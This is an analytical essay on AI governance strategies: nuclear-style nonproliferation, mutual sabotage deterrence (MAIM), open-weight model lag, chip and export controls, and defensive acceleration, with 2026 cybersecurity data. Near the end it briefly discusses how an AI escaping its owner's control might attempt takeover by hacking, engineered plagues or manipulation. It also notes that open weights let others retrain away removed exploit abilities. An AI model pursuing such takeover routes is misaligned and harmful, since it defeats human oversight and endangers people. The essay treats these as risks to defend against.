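President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognised five nuclear powers. The other members promised not to acquire the bomb, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew in 2003, and the five have not disarmed. Still, nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than Kennedy feared, though probably in part because of American security guarantees to allies.

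Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues ask why the NPT fared better than the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. This favours the order in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where rivals first become vulnerable to each other and then cooperate against everyone else, and counts against any plan that depends on China accepting a permanent American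 lead.

The physical comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging. A bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large facilities can produce and which give off radiation. Chips are similar in that few factories can make them, but they emit nothing a border detector could pick up, and most of their uses are harmless. A model's weights have no nuclear equivalent. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Stored at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

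Running the model is harder than carrying it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi K3 would fill eighteen of them. MIRI's draft treaty would let no one keep more than sixteen outside a monitored facility. So although chip controls can't recover stolen weights, they can still limit how many copies a thief runs at full speed, provided that companies renting out chips check their customers.

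### Would the threat of sabotage hold?

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including that an attack is unmistakable, that its source is clear and that retaliation will almost certainly succeed. They judge that MAIM fails four of these and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state would strike a project before its completion, much as the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme. That makes the conditions about tracing an attacker and surviving a first strike irrelevant, but it makes the remaining ones more important, since a state that plans to strike early has to know when to do so.

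A rival might not see a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites, and that even a visible data centre reveals little about how capable its model is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that spies already have good access to AI companies because security there is poor. Both points describe AI development as it was in 2025, and it is odd for a nonproliferation strategy to rely on poor security. Security weak enough to let Chinese intelligence watch a project may also let it copy the weights, and stopping them from spreading further would then depend on China's security as much as America's. A middle level of protection might keep out criminals and still admit foreign spies. Delaney accepts in a December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations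 in ASI Deterrence*, that people who want MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

The dispute over red lines is similar. AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line, and add that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though the exact threshold is untested. But a rival can recognise an attack on a power grid more easily than it can tell when AI-assisted research, which companies already do, has become fully autonomous. There may also be little time to react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky's call to bomb rogue data centres assumes that governments can detect a dangerous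 stage of progress and interrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, but one critic fears it could take only days or weeks, which would make the line useless.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that sabotage might not deter even if rivals can see the project and agree on the line, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *c* the extra harm that a sabotaged country suffers beyond losing its project. The expected value of racing is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pc*, and the value of stopping is zero. If *c* is zero, racing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *p* is 80%, stopping is better only if *c* exceeds a quarter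 of *V*.

Hendrycks and Khoja can point to real sources of extra harm, such as the cost of hardening data centres and the hostility of every other power. But the risk of war may be the only harm large enough to deter a government that values dominance very highly, which would mean that the threat deters because it is dangerous.

That danger is the most serious objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was riskier than letting the United States win. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create the risk of war anyway, and that agreed steps and open channels would reduce it. This is a good answer to someone who would otherwise race, but it is less convincing if the alternative is negotiating a halt.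 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also accept that racing raises the risk of nuclear war, but can't tell whether deterrence would raise it more. They describe how the agreed steps could fail. If AI made data centres nearly immune to hacking, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden training run was under way there.

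Delaney puts numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months and, if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of a standoff. The estimate leaves out the best case, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. But it covers only whether the standoff comes about, and Delaney treats whether it would last for years or decades as a separate question. If it had a 50% chance of lasting that long, the figure would fall to about 13%.

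### How long does denial last?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model this way, nobody needs to steal it. The other barriers can therefore achieve less the sooner an open-weight model matches the first closed model with some dangerous ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap with its own index of general ability, and estimated the gap in hacking separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions so that developers can't train on them.

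| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Average on its index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
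| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks suggest that public scores somewhat overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, but every estimate of their lag is still under a year. Suppose that better security prevented theft for five years and chip controls kept a terrorist group from training its own model for ten. If another developer published an equally capable model after three months, the group could get it then. For hacking, the wait would be six or seven months. Unless governments also restrict the release of weights, security and chip controls now delay access by only months.

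Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), as Maier describes. That is better than nothing, but anyone with the weights can try to restore the ability through further training. Other open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

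The United States can't stop dangerous models from spreading through published weights on its own. If only Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Raschka's figures imply that the delay would rise from 93 days to at most 177. To lengthen it further, American companies would have to stop too. China has some reason to agree to stop, since a terrorist with a dangerous model threatens it too, but its companies compete with better-funded American companies by releasing open-weight models.

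American pressure hasn't so far stopped Chinese labs from releasing capable models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a campaign by US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on a widely used index at its launch, against 58 for the leading closed model. This doesn't prove that the campaign and the chip controls are useless, because the gap might be even smaller without them.

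The chip controls have loosened. A rule from the end of the Biden administration would have regulated advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. It put countries into three groups, with almost no limits for close allies, a ban for China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That July, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended stricter enforcement of the remaining controls and better access to American AI for partner countries. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the earlier limit, to approved customers in China.

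The US government has meanwhile applied export controls to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The episode shows that a government can take a closed model off the market within days because it runs on its owner's computers, but an order like this could not recall an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

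### Is it an end state?

Nonproliferation only partly provides the security that Convergence Analysis requires of an end state. It reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, but does much less to reduce the risk from those who keep the technology. Suppose five states have advanced AI and each has a 0.2% chance a year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them loses control is then about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. To bring the total down to 1% a century, each would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 50,000 a year. Whether any state can do that depends on alignment, which nonproliferation doesn't solve.

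Deterrence could help or hinder alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might give researchers more time, but states in a standoff might also train their AI systems to seek power over rivals, which would make a loss of control more likely. MAIM also doesn't protect people from their own governments. A state that denies advanced AI to its citizens as well as to terrorists has a powerful way to control its citizens, and the threat of foreign sabotage gives it another reason for secrecy.

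Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently, because improvements in algorithms and chips don't depend on a few large data centres that a rival can attack. As these improvements accumulate, smaller and better-hidden projects will be able to pass today's frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify more reliably. On their account, MAIM is therefore a way of reaching an end state, and the inspection methods for the next arrangement have to be ready before data centres stop being good targets.

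## Could defensive technology stay ahead of attack?

Even a few months' delay before dangerous AI spreads is worth having if somebody uses the time to prepare. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, expect dangerous abilities to reach many people eventually. They want secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air to be in place before then.

### Changing the order of inventions

The underlying idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which proposed "differential technological development". This means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less dangerous. Bostrom doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine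 that copies itself in the wild. Governments can still influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, the order in which they arrive.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues divide the technologies worth speeding up into three classes: safety, defensive and substitute. They argue that the approach works only where people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival, and that both are sometimes possible. The examples below come from a book chapter of the same title by Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, which explains the classes.

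| Class | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Fossil-fuel power; research that makes viruses spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture; weak points built into a modified virus |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts; a vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
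| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power; vaccines that don't use a live virus |

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean travel. If vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.

### Protection without a protector

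Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea its current name, d/acc, in a 2023 essay. He uses the "d" to mean decentralised and democratic as well as defensive. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who can protect themselves don't need a powerful protector. A protector can also be wrong, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

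In this end state, protection stays ahead of attack. Convergence Analysis judges that such a world would be secure and would keep options open, since a dangerous technology would only have to be delayed until the defences against it were ready. To get there, governments would fund defensive research, reward companies that do it, and prohibit some offensive technologies. AI companies could also let defenders use a powerful new model before anyone else.

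Buterin imagines how this might work in a 2042 pandemic that ends in two months. Pocket air testers can detect the virus within a day of scientists sequencing it, and a vaccine that hospitals can make themselves is weeks away. Most buildings already filter their air, and 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected.

Such partial measures could be enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then follow the rules so well that they infect nobody, the average falls to 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, and 1,000 cases lead to only about 1,500 more. Without the filters, the average would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing. The same would happen with the filters if the virus were twice as contagious. So defences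 that easily stop a natural virus might fail against one designed to beat them.

### Who would pay, and for what?

Clean air and secure code also protect people who haven't paid for them, so companies have too little reason to provide them. Convergence Analysis sees this as a serious obstacle, since private companies lead AI development and seek profit. Buterin admits that his preference for open, decentralised tools makes it even harder to earn money from them, and he wants new ways of funding public goods. Some private money is available through a start-up programme promoted on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The programme offered founders living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. This may help to start a company, but it won't pay for public works such as refitting the ventilation in a country's schools.

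Sandberg is more hopeful about funding, because a defensive project can begin once a single funder believes in it, while a ban can fail if a single laboratory ignores it. He also points to solar power, where years of support brought prices down. The price of a solar panel falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. But people were already buying electricity, and solar panels offered a cheaper way to get it. Hardly anyone buys protection against a catastrophe that has never happened, so governments would probably have to be the main customers.

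Buterin also suggests making people who own or operate equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to improve its security. However, a hospital usually can't write its own security updates, only install them, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive if the damages would be more than anyone could pay.

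Governments would also have to know which technologies to support, but many serve attack and defence equally well. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells the story, thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes a virus more contagious, or when the technology improves gradually. He thinks it is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which include AI.

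The principle of differential development leaves room for disagreement about superintelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to speed up, because it could help against other dangers, such as hostile nanotechnology. MIRI's researchers would put it at the top of the list to slow down. Sandberg reports that people in AI safety still argue about this, since going without superintelligence also leaves humanity exposed to dangers it might have prevented. The principle is therefore more useful for choosing between a vaccine and a weapon than for deciding how fast to build advanced AI.

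### Gaps in the defences

Air filters also protect people in buildings without them, by slowing the spread of the disease. Other defences are only as good as their weakest point. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens, and Sandberg wants research into better checks that don't depend on a list. If 95% of companies screened their orders, a terrorist could still go to one of the others, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Screening would have to cover nearly every supplier and machine in the world, which would take international agreement as well as good software.

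Slowing offensive technology also takes agreement. Convergence Analysis points out that if the slowdown has to be international, defensive acceleration faces the same fear of cheating as a moratorium. Buterin found a related criticism the most compelling of those he received: if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them in another three, there is no time to build all the defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well.

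If liability is not enough, Buterin proposes a way to temporarily limit AI hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt a particular company or army. In an emergency, the signatories could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Countries would have to agree to this short moratorium before the emergency, but they might accept it more easily than an open-ended ban because it would restrict almost nothing until it was used. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

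### Could defence win everywhere?

The MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher think defensive acceleration could reduce some risks but doubt it could succeed on its own. Once advanced AI reaches terrorists, threats of retaliation won't stop those willing to die, so defenders have to block every weapon capable of mass destruction. Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to remain far easier to build than to defend against.

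Succeeding everywhere is hard. If there are five separate ways to cause a catastrophe, and defence has a 95% chance of holding against each of them for a century, the chance that it holds against all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Barnett and Scher suggest that strict control over the materials for dangerous technologies could improve the odds, but that this would probably require much more government involvement, which Buterin hoped to avoid.

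They also argue that the plan depends on alignment being fairly easy, because AI would keep getting more powerful while the defences were built up. Buterin answers that an AI trying to take over would need some method, such as hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, and that we can develop defences against each. Such defences could well stop a moderately capable system that had escaped its owner's control. They would help less against a superintelligence that found a method nobody had prepared for, or against an AI that people had already put in charge of the power grid and that had no need to hack it. Supporters can reply that alignment research is itself a safety technology, and that differential development would speed it up. But the plan would then work only if that research succeeded before AI became too powerful to contain, which MIRI's team considers unlikely without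 a halt.

For these reasons, Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another end state, such as a moratorium. A moratorium would give defenders the years that Buterin's critics say they lack, and good defences would limit the damage if the moratorium collapsed.

### The test in cybersecurity

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable tool. This early access is a form of defensive acceleration, but it lacks the decentralisation Buterin advocates, because one company chose the defenders.

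Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill that attackers need most. Defenders can also use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious and decide what to fix first, but they still need a fix.

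The head start was also short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, attackers could expect a model comparable to Mythos Preview, without such safeguards, by about October or November.

By then, maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) had fixed only a small part of what AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, or about 4% fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The true figure may be somewhat higher if maintainers fixed flaws that nobody marked,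 and the count doesn't show how many of the remaining flaws are dangerous. Still, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and another model may find it too.

Microsoft did far better, fixing more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. It credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Microsoft can pay engineers to write and test fixes and can send them to users automatically. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who gain little from a longer list of problems. AI has made flaws easy to find, so additional public money would probably do more good if it were spent on repairs. Users then have to install the fixes quickly, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

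Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of the flaws had probably been there for years, and defenders can repair only the ones they know about, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous.

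The total number of flaws doubled while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. If AI had merely turned up obscure flaws that no attacker would use, the number exploited would have stayed at about 700 and the share would have halved. Part of the increase may come from better detection of attacks, and the figures don't show how much damage each attack did or how many attacks there would have been without the extra patches. The figures are no evidence that defence pulled ahead in 2026, but they don't prove that attackers did either.

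These figures do not apply directly to biology. Software is in some ways easier to defend, because a fix can be copied to millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If repairs lag this far behind even in software, physical defences may well take longer. However, an air filter works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, whereas programmers usually have to repair flaws one at a time. Falling behind could also be worse in biology, because an engineered pandemic might leave too few people to learn from it, while companies and governments have survived many years of successful hacking and could keep improving their defences after each attack.
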